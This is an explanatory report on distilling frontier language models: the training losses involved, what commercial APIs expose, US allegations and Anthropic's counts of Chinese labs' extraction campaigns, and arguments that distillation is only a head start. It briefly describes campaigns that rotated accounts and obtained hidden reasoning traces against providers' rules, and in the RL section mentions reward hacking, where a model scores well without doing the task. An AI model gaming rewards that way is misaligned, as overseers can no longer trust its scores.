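# Distillation from frontier AI models as a way for weaker developers to catch up, and its limits

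## What distillation is and what an outside developer can see

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies first used it to make small, fast versions of their own large, slow models. Developers without a leading model now use it too. For the price of ordinary access, they can collect answers from a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) and train on them. Researchers and companies disagree about how close this can bring a weaker developer to the frontier. Much depends on when in training the developer uses the teacher's outputs, and on how much of the teacher an outsider can see.

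Strictly, distillation means training a student model to match a teacher model's output probabilities. Most people now use the word for any training of a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, a shift described in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects. This report uses the looser sense, which applies whether or not the stronger model's owner agrees to the training.

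### How developers make a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The system writes by drawing a token according to those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the process. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine the logits.

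Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Nobody has to label this text, because each prediction can be checked against the token that actually comes next. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of language, facts and skills, but it tends to continue a user's text instead of replying to it.

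Midtraining is a shorter stage that uses the same next-token objective on more carefully selected text, such as mathematics, good code or worked problems. Much of this text is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote or rewrote it.

Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts. People once wrote most of these answers by hand, but models now write many of them. SFT uses much less data than pretraining. According to Interconnects, the SFT set for Olmo 3, an openly documented American model, has 20 billion tokens, and a set ten times larger would be very reasonable.

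Reinforcement learning (RL) instead uses tasks that come with a way to score attempts, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. The model writes the attempts itself, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call this on-policy training because the text comes from the model being trained; training on text from any other source is off-policy. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing used in RL, according to Interconnects, and another model's text cannot replace them.

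A developer can therefore use a teacher's text directly in pretraining, midtraining or SFT, where the model learns to imitate text, but in RL the teacher can at most help indirectly. Interconnects describes most distillation traffic as data processing, in which a developer uses many tokens of a model's output to clean and refine existing material and keeps a few good tokens for training.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

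Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with the earlier discovery that a single small model could be taught what a large group of models had learned. They wanted to make models easier to deploy, because the best systems of the time averaged the predictions of many networks and took too much computing power to run for large numbers of users.

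Their argument relied on the probabilities that a trained model gives to wrong answers. An image classifier that sees a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the one for "carrot". The ratio shows how the classifier generalizes, which the label "BMW" alone does not.

For a language model the same idea applies at each position in a text. Write p_T(v) for the probability that the teacher gives to token v in some context, and p_S(v) for the student's. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

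L(full) = −Σ_v p_T(v) log p_S(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This quantity, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Even then it does not reach zero; what remains is the teacher's own uncertainty about the next token.

Very small probabilities hardly affect this sum. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher gives a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. To fix this, they divided all logits by a number, called the temperature, before applying softmax, which flattens the distribution and makes the small probabilities large enough to matter. The student trains at the same temperature and returns to the normal setting afterwards.

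Experiments on handwritten digits show how much a student can learn from those values. A large teacher network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller student network trained alone made 146. When the student also had to match the teacher's softened probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they raised one parameter that controls how readily the network answers "3", the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, though it had seen none in training. They chose the size of that correction using the test set, so the figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. Still, the student can only have learned the shape of a 3 from the teacher's estimates of how much the other digits resembled one.

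### Learning from the teacher's text

The text-only form comes from machine translation. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) first applied the formula above word by word, then considered matching the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences. That would require summing over every possible sentence, which is infeasible because the number of sentences grows exponentially with length. They replaced the sum with one sentence, the best translation the teacher could find by beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations at every step. The student then trained on the teacher's translations as it would have on human ones.

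On English-to-German translation, students that trained on the teacher's sentences did better than those that trained on its word probabilities, and on Thai-to-English the two were about level. They did so even though a single sentence carries little of the teacher's total probability, an average of 1.3% on German-to-English. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, reports that training on probabilities is now called "soft" distillation and training on the chosen words "hard" distillation.

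A commercial model today normally answers by sampling, without beam search. Kim and Rush mention that variant only in a footnote, but it is the one that matters for an outsider. If the teacher's draw at some position is the token y, the loss is

L(text) = −log p_S(y)

This is the same loss used in pretraining and SFT, so a developer needs no special software and can treat the teacher's answers as one more dataset. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls fine-tuning on such answers the de facto standard when the teacher is proprietary, and computes the loss only on the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. Distillation from text alone is called "black-box" or "logit-free".

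The two losses are equal in expectation. The teacher samples token v with probability p_T(v), and the student's loss on that token is −log p_S(v). The average loss over many draws is therefore the sum, over all tokens, of p_T(v) times −log p_S(v), which is L(full). For a whole answer, the logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum, so the same equality holds at each position, in the contexts that occur in the teacher's own writing. With unlimited samples, a student would reach the same result with either loss.

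The equality assumes that the text is sampled from the teacher's probabilities without bias. Commercial settings come close to this. According to Anthropic's documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, recent Claude models run at a temperature of 1 and sample from the most likely tokens that together hold 99% of the probability, and customers cannot change either setting. Developers often break the assumption on purpose to get better training data. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) trained small web-browsing agents on only the teacher's successful demonstrations. A student trained on such data learns to imitate the teacher's successful attempts, which are a better target than its average attempt.

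Text adds noise. Suppose that after the words "The committee postponed the" the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "vote", 0.3 to "meeting" and 0.1 to "decision", while the student assigns them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The table shows the loss in each case (using natural logarithms) and how hard one training step pushes each word's logit up or down. The push is the target probability minus the student's.

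| What the student sees | How often | Loss | Push on "vote" | Push on "meeting" | Push on "decision" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three probabilities | always | 1.29 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| The word "vote" | 60% | 1.61 | +0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| The word "meeting" | 30% | 0.69 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| The word "decision" | 10% | 1.20 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.7 |

The average of the three lower rows, weighted by how often each occurs, exactly equals the top row, but each one alone is a poor guide. Four times in ten, the sample pushes the student's probability for "vote" down, although it is already far too low. Training on logits gives the student the correct push every time.

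A developer could estimate the three probabilities by counting, but would need about 2,400 draws in the same context to get the 0.6 to within roughly a percentage point. Long contexts don't repeat that often. Sending the same prompt again gives a fresh draw of the first token, after which the answers diverge. Two draws from this distribution agree 46% of the time, so two answers would agree through ten such choices about four times in ten thousand. A few hundred tokens into an answer, practically every context is unique, so the teacher's text shows only one of the three words there and gives no information about the other two.

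Text works as well as it does because the student uses the same parameters for all contexts, so the errors from thousands of similar sentences largely cancel. Many tokens are also almost determined by context, like the second half of a familiar name or a closing bracket, and there one sample shows nearly everything that matters. According to Hinton and colleagues, full probabilities have an advantage when the teacher is uncertain, because each example then carries much more information and the training signal varies much less from one example to the next. The main drawback of losing the logits is therefore that the student needs more text. That is manageable for a fine-tuning set of some billions of tokens but much harder for a pretraining corpus of trillions.

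### What a commercial API returns

Outside developers reach a closed model through its API, the paid interface that takes requests from other software and sends back answers. The API always returns the text of the answer and sometimes returns probabilities too. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* lists an option that returns the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Real vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, but 20 would cover the committee example completely and most of the probability in most ordinary contexts.

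However, the option does not work with some models, notably reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error to expect from GPT-5 series models: log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Anthropic states that its compatibility layer, which lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude, ignores requests for log probabilities and leaves the corresponding field empty.

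An outside developer might also want the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes while it works towards an answer. The trace can be far longer than the answer. OpenAI gives a range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Its API does not return the raw trace for current models such as GPT-6.2 Astra; customers can request a summary, but they receive the trace itself only in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Claude. No setting returns the raw trace, and a separate model writes the summaries, which recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 provide only on request. For the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series, Google's *Gemini thinking* also documents summaries on request and an encrypted record of the rest. All three companies charge for the full hidden trace, although customers can neither read it nor train models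 on it.

The teacher generated its answer after a long reasoning trace, but the student is trained on only the question and the answer. The equality of the two losses still holds for the visible text, but the target is harder to learn because the student must get from question to answer without the intermediate steps. How much this hurts in practice is an empirical question addressed later.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have neither restriction. Whoever runs the model can read every logit and usually the reasoning as well. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms that its open-weight gpt-oss models give developers the raw trace that the company withholds in its API. But the strongest teacher models are closed, as Ishmam and Marino observe.

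Even a full set of logits may be hard for the student to use, because each family of models has its own vocabulary and splits text into tokens in its own way. The first formula pairs p_T(v) with p_S(v) for the same token v, so, as Ishmam and Marino note, methods of this kind assume a shared vocabulary. Suppose the teacher has a single token for "distillation" and the student builds the word from "distill" and "ation". The student then has no token to pair with the teacher's "distillation", and the teacher gives no probabilities for the student's second step, predicting "ation". The student's probability for "distill" should equal the teacher's total probability for "distill", "distillation", "distillery" and every other word with that beginning, some of which will be missing from a list of 20. A developer can map one vocabulary to the other, but this takes extra work and is only approximate.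 Training on the teacher's text avoids the problem, because the student's software splits that text into the student's own tokens.

### Distilling one's own model and distilling a rival's

A company that owns both models faces none of these obstacles. It has the logits and the traces, and the models share a vocabulary if they descend from the same base. In-house distillation is therefore routine. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of developers' technical reports, finds the classic large-to-small version in Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. According to the Qwen3 report, distilling the small models took about a tenth of the computing time of RL and gave better results.

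A newer use of distillation has spread among the leading developers this year. For DeepSeek-V4, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a specialist for each domain and distilled them all into one model. NVIDIA did the same for Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialists. The teachers in these cases are usually no larger than the student. They are versions of the same base model, each trained further in one field with RL. They score every token the student writes, which requires probabilities that a closed API does not provide.

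A company can distill its own model without using logits. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's written traces. Those smaller models came from other companies and had their own vocabularies. An outsider could have applied the same technique to the same text. Outsiders are at a greater disadvantage when the teacher's owner hides the traces, as the American companies now do.

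The remaining difference is contractual. Anthropic's 2026 support article *Preserved thinking* states that the company's Usage Policy and Terms of Service prohibit "illicit distillation", meaning the extraction of a model's capabilities to train another model without authorization. Anthropic does not object to the technique itself, which it has called a widely used and legitimate training method in a statement quoted by Interconnects. OpenAI lets customers store a model's answers for use in OpenAI's own distillation product.

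Bans on using a model's outputs for competing purposes predate the present dispute. According to the newsletter Interconnects, American academics and builders of open models debated these bans anxiously in 2022 and 2023 because many of them were training on outputs from commercial APIs. The worry faded later in 2024, and the newsletter reported in early 2026 that no provider had taken action against any of the smaller developers.

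## The view that distillation is the main reason weaker developers keep up

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1. Its reported training cost of roughly $6 million was a small fraction of what American laboratories were spending. DeepSeek may have found a much cheaper way to build a frontier model, or it may have trained on outputs collected through the APIs of American companies, which had already paid for the hard part of the work. US officials now favor the second explanation and apply it to Chinese developers in general.

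### Who holds the view, and how strongly

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They said it shortens development and saves money, and argued that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek cautioned there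 that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

An unnamed US official said in a Reuters investigation that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

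People outside government who make the same accusation tend to attribute less of China's progress to distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In a separate essay on where AI might stand in 2028, Anthropic says the laboratories are close behind because of talent, loopholes in export controls, and distillation together. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. His remark appears in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. The article favors sanctions but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much capability a campaign yields.

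The accusations against DeepSeek are the oldest. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people they linked to DeepSeek were taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI began to raise the matter privately soon after R1 appeared. Taipei Times (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes a memo that OpenAI sent to the House select committee on China in February 2026. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs" and of hiding the activity in new ways. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically. According to Lawfare, Google also reported an attack that month, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. The claim that Chinese companies distill American models therefore does not depend on one accuser, but more evidence is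 needed to show that distillation explains most of their progress.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic published most of the public numbers, one set in February 2026 and another in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). An exchange is one request and Claude's answer to it. Each daily average below is the total number of exchanges divided by the number of days, assuming that the window for Alibaba and Moonshot covers all of May, June and July.

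| Disclosure | Company | Window | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not given | 150,000 | – | reasoning, grading, rewritten answers to politically sensitive questions |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | not given | 3.4 million | – | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not given | 13 million | – | coding and tool use by agents |
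| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.6 million | reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 250,000 | reasoning traces |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 860,000 | reasoning traces |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 200,000 | reasoning traces, data cleaning, cybersecurity skills |
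| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 20,000 | examples for SFT and RL |

DeepSeek's total in the second disclosure is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high because its window was much shorter. Alibaba's activity seems to have grown within its window. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, cites an earlier Anthropic count of 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba between April 22 and June 5. If both counts used the same method, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came in the eight weeks after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day. Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day. The rise since February could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

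All these companies wanted skills that are expensive to develop: reasoning through hard problems, writing code, and operating software tools over many steps. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, a use of teacher models that a later section covers. By the summer, the main target was Claude's hidden reasoning trace, which several companies obtained in breach of Anthropic's rules.

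Anthropic got its clearest view of how such a campaign works from MiniMax's, which it discovered before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Evidently MiniMax thought distilling from the newest model was worth an immediate change of plan.

Only Anthropic holds the records behind these counts, and it has an interest in how people read them because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on advanced chips. In its February post, it argued that observers had wrongly taken Chinese progress as a sign that the controls were failing. SCSP, whose report is sympathetic to the accusation, still labels the figures as allegations from the provider that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic said it attributed the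 February campaigns using technical traces in the requests, details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases reports from other companies that saw the same actors. That is reasonable evidence of who sent the requests, but it doesn't show what effect the requests had on the resulting models.

### From effort to effect

In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI infer directly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' work. The fuller argument is that these companies employ good engineers, who can train one model with Claude's answers and another without them and compare the results. They would be unlikely to have kept thousands of accounts running, replaced the ones Anthropic closed and experimented at length to get at the hidden reasoning if the gain were negligible.

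That is persuasive up to a point, but the companies' persistence shows only that the benefit exceeds the cost, which their accusers put very low. Just Security describes the incentive as "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost", and the advisory mentions developers sharing bulk subscriptions to save money. At that cost, even a modest improvement would justify a very large campaign. The agencies also give no figures for the companies' other work, such as their own data collection, experiments and computing, so there is nothing to compare the campaigns with.

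The counts also mix several activities. Anthropic reports that over 3 million of Zhipu's exchanges took place in one ten-day period and that most of them were used to clean text Zhipu had already extracted. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed those customers Claude's answers. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training, but Anthropic does not know how many. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and its RL environments, the tasks and scoring systems on which a model practices. This kind of help could speed up a laboratory's research and let it catch up considerably, but the student model learns from Claude's answers only if they go into its training data. Some of what the accusers call distillation is ordinary use of a coding tool by people whom Anthropic does not allow to use it.

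A second argument is that answers can be reused. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. The American model solves a hard problem once, and the Chinese team can train on the solution as often as it likes. For a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's count in the table is about 14,000 times as large as that training set. The Shanghai project would have been pointless if the value of distillation depended mainly on volume.

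Reuse makes good examples easy to obtain, but that does not show that they were what these developers lacked most. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Reuters notes that distillation does not reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

The rest of the Reuters review is stronger evidence that distillation is widespread in China than that it keeps Chinese developers near the frontier. Reporters went through more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba researchers, for example, used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Researchers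 from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to produce such plans. Their paper dates from February 2026, when GPT-4o was nearly two years old. Work like this makes small models useful for particular jobs, but it is little evidence of how Moonshot or DeepSeek trained their largest models.

The third argument is that distillation improves a student model beyond the subjects it was taught. A model's general reasoning affects nearly every task, so a laboratory that captures the reasoning also improves its model in areas it never asked about. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation gave significant gains in reasoning, coding and tool use with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. It also reports that a distilled model could help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology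 or cybersecurity even when the exchanges contained little about either. This is the most direct evidence on the accusers' side, because Anthropic trained students and examined them. However, the report doesn't give the sizes of those gains or describe the student models, including what they could do beforehand. A weak student might gain a great deal from data that would barely help one already near the frontier, and only results from a student near the frontier would bear on DeepSeek or Alibaba.

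Finally, distillation is an obvious possible explanation for how Chinese developers stay close to American ones with far less computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. Other factors could also make up for the missing chips. The same article describes smuggled chips, rented computing in third countries, and training data carried physically to data centers in Southeast Asia. It also usually costs less to repeat a result than to achieve it first, even for a developer who has only read about it.

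The timing fits the "main reason" claim poorly. SCSP charts the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. By its approximate readings, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and 3 points in January 2025. The gap then widened to about 9 points by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before them, and the gap grew during their first year. Earlier distillation may have escaped notice, though, and without the campaigns the Chinese companies might have fallen further behind. SCSP also cautions that converging benchmark scores don't show how much progress was home-grown and how much came from distillation.

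### The teachers named for V3 and R1

The advisory's most specific evidence is a list of the American models each company used. The NSA, CISA and FBI name twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. The models' release dates make this claim hard to accept as written.

| Period | American models on the list released then | Versions of V3 and R1 released then |
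|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3 (December 2024) |
| January to June 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | R1 (January), V3-0324 (March), R1-0528 (May) |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.1 (August), V3.2-Exp (September) |
| October to December 2025 | none | V3.2 (December) |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names that OpenAI used. They probably refer to small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

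Eight of the twelve models did not exist when DeepSeek released the first R1. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly distilled them. The most likely explanation is that the agencies use "V3" and "R1" for whole families of models. DeepSeek kept updating both under the same names, and the March and May 2025 updates could have drawn on the Claude and Gemini models available at the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out the same day as V3.2-Exp, so of the versions in the table, only December's V3.2 could have learned from it. Even then, the advisory's end date of mid-2025 is wrong. The MiniMax entry similarly lists Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a teacher for M2, which MiniMax had released in October. A later update to M2 would explain that too.

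DeepSeek may still have distilled American models, but the list provides very little evidence about V3 and R1, the models from the winter of 2024–25 whose low cost started the argument. The only listed models that could have contributed to those two are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small variant, none of which wrote long reasoning traces before answering. R1 was generally compared with o1, which did reason at length but is not on the list. Microsoft and OpenAI's earlier accusations do concern that period, but neither company has published data showing what DeepSeek gained.

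### The replies

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer when Chan, reporting for the Associated Press, asked them about the advisory. DeepSeek's researchers had told reviewers of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published a year earlier, that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that the web pages used in pretraining would have included some AI-written text.

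China's Foreign Ministry attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" and urged Washington to stop making unfounded accusations. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique used worldwide, accused the United States of politicizing a commercial question to protect its monopoly in computing power, and said China would take countermeasures if Washington acted against its companies. The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, since American companies have disclosed that they distill Chinese models. They do, but Chinese developers publish those models' weights for anyone to use, whereas Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. A longer Chinese text from Xinhua discusses that difference and calls such geographic restrictions an abuse of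 market power. A US official told Reuters that, at private meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as standard practice but were open to acting against outright theft of intellectual property, though they made no commitments.

Others have pointed to how American companies got their own data. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, points out that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of training on their books without permission. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has noted the same irony, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This criticism concerns whether Anthropic is entitled to complain, not whether distillation works. Global Times also quotes Tian Feng, who formerly headed a research institute at the Chinese AI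 company SenseTime, as saying that Chinese companies advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. In September, Anthropic said SenseTime was among the companies that had distilled Claude.

Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Their account is still compatible with the American view, because a developer can obtain much of its data by distillation.

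## The view that distillation is a useful head start

Some people who train models on distilled data think US officials overrate distillation. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has led post-training work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the maker of Olmo, wrote in February 2026 that he would not call distillation a crucial factor in Chinese laboratories' post-training. In June, Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, called its effect "oversold" and doubted that losing access to American models would hamper those laboratories much. Both still see some use in text generated by teacher models. Zyphra trains on it, and Lambert concedes that a laboratory can gain a great deal from it in a field where it has no training process of its own. Both think distillation gets a developer started but most of the work comes afterwards, which is similar to what the two people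 familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters.

### The work that follows the first examples

In *How distillation is used today* (August 2026), Lambert says distillation matters most in SFT and midtraining, where text from the teacher model introduces ways of reasoning. SFT sets have typically held around a million prompts with good answers. In February, he had estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges with Claude totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, at least seven times the SFT set for Olmo 3, and accepted that this much text could meaningfully improve a model. But the developer still has to work out which answers help, because some teachers make a student worse and the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

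Lambert's example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American laboratories are far ahead. A developer trying to catch up could collect physics problems, buy a frontier model's solutions and fine-tune on them. It would then have to generate and filter more examples, fine-tune again and finish with extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert says it takes a great deal of such work to get from a first supervised fine-tuning dataset to a model like Z.AI's GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3. He also thinks those two models came too early to have been distilled from Claude Fable 5, though they could have been distilled from older Claude models.

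Millidge attributes the real leaps in ability to RL on tasks with checkable answers, and a teacher's text can only prepare a model for that training. The preparation is useful because a model learns nothing from a task if it never succeeds at it. Chris Barber and JS Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and the startups that sell them RL tasks, and several wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. A batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing a success if the success rate is 2%, but only a 6% chance if it is 0.1%. Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions can lift a model from the lower rate to the higher one.

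A developer without a teacher model can instead sample many attempts from its own model, fine-tune on the best ones and repeat, which Millidge says works well but wastes some computing power. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model with no example solutions. Millidge admits that the result was less efficient and "slightly wonky".

OpenAI's record supports the claim that RL can produce large gains. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so about 18 months of progress came from post-training alone.

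RL at that scale needs many environments and tasks. A laboratory might build a copy of Airbnb's website, ask the model to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and check its answer. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find the fix in later versions of the code. Preventing this takes many rounds of revision. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and an accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000.

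At those prices, the 24,667 coding tasks that DeepSeek used for V3.2 would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. DeepSeek extracted them from the code-sharing site GitHub instead, according to Kourabi and Patel. That took engineering skill, which a developer does not gain by collecting another model's answers.

A teacher model can still help with this stage, as Claude did for Alibaba and DeepSeek. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's early use of Claude as a grader was too small to have had much effect, and that a model as expensive as Fable is too expensive to use as a grader during RL.

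Millidge concludes from this that distillation is becoming less important. Before developers scaled up RL, SFT accounted for much more of a model's improvement over its base. But SFT's smaller share now doesn't necessarily make distillation less important. If RL on hard problems could begin only after fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions, every later gain would depend on those solutions, however few there were. His argument therefore depends on his claim that a developer can start RL without a teacher's solutions at an acceptable cost.

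DeepSeek's record gives this view some support from outside the laboratories. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude in Anthropic's February count, yet its models are among China's most powerful. Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek was much larger, but it covers only July and DeepSeek had released V4 in April, so it doesn't undermine the comparison for V4. However, Anthropic could count only the Claude traffic it detected, and DeepSeek may have distilled other models as well.

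### Answers from experts and answers from models

Leading American laboratories also buy worked solutions, but from people. Companies such as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI recruit doctors, lawyers and scientists to solve problems, write down their reasoning and grade models' answers. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). According to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026), which summarized a report by The Information, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, and pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

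Millidge calls this distillation from humans. In his account, Western laboratories distill from experts, while Chinese ones distill from Western models and from each other because it is far cheaper and gives much of the same quality. If a model costs $25 per million tokens, an exchange of 20,000 tokens, which is within the range Lambert assumed for the Claude campaigns, costs 50 cents. One hour of the attorney's time costs as much as 800 such exchanges. The model also responds immediately, whereas Millidge describes managing human contractors as expensive, slow and annoying.

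The saving is possible because the American company has already paid the experts and trained a model on their work, so its customers get some of the benefit for the price of the tokens. Anthropic likewise complains that competitors can acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost. The two sides disagree about what a follower would do without this saving. Millidge says China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, so a laboratory there could pay more and carry on.

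Lambert is less sure that answers from models can replace answers from people. In an interview with Grace Shao, *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, he predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would pull ahead in law, health care and finance because he didn't expect Chinese laboratories to pay for costly data from experts in those fields. If cheap model answers were nearly as good, the lack of expert data would not hold those laboratories back.

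### Access to a model as rented computing power

Lambert's other economic argument is that distillation helps developers that are short of chips. Generating good training text with a large model takes a lot of computing power, and a developer that buys the text through an API uses the provider's chips instead of its own. Export controls leave some Chinese laboratories with more money than they can spend on chips, and Lambert sees API access as one of their few other ways to get computing power. It is also much easier to arrange than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

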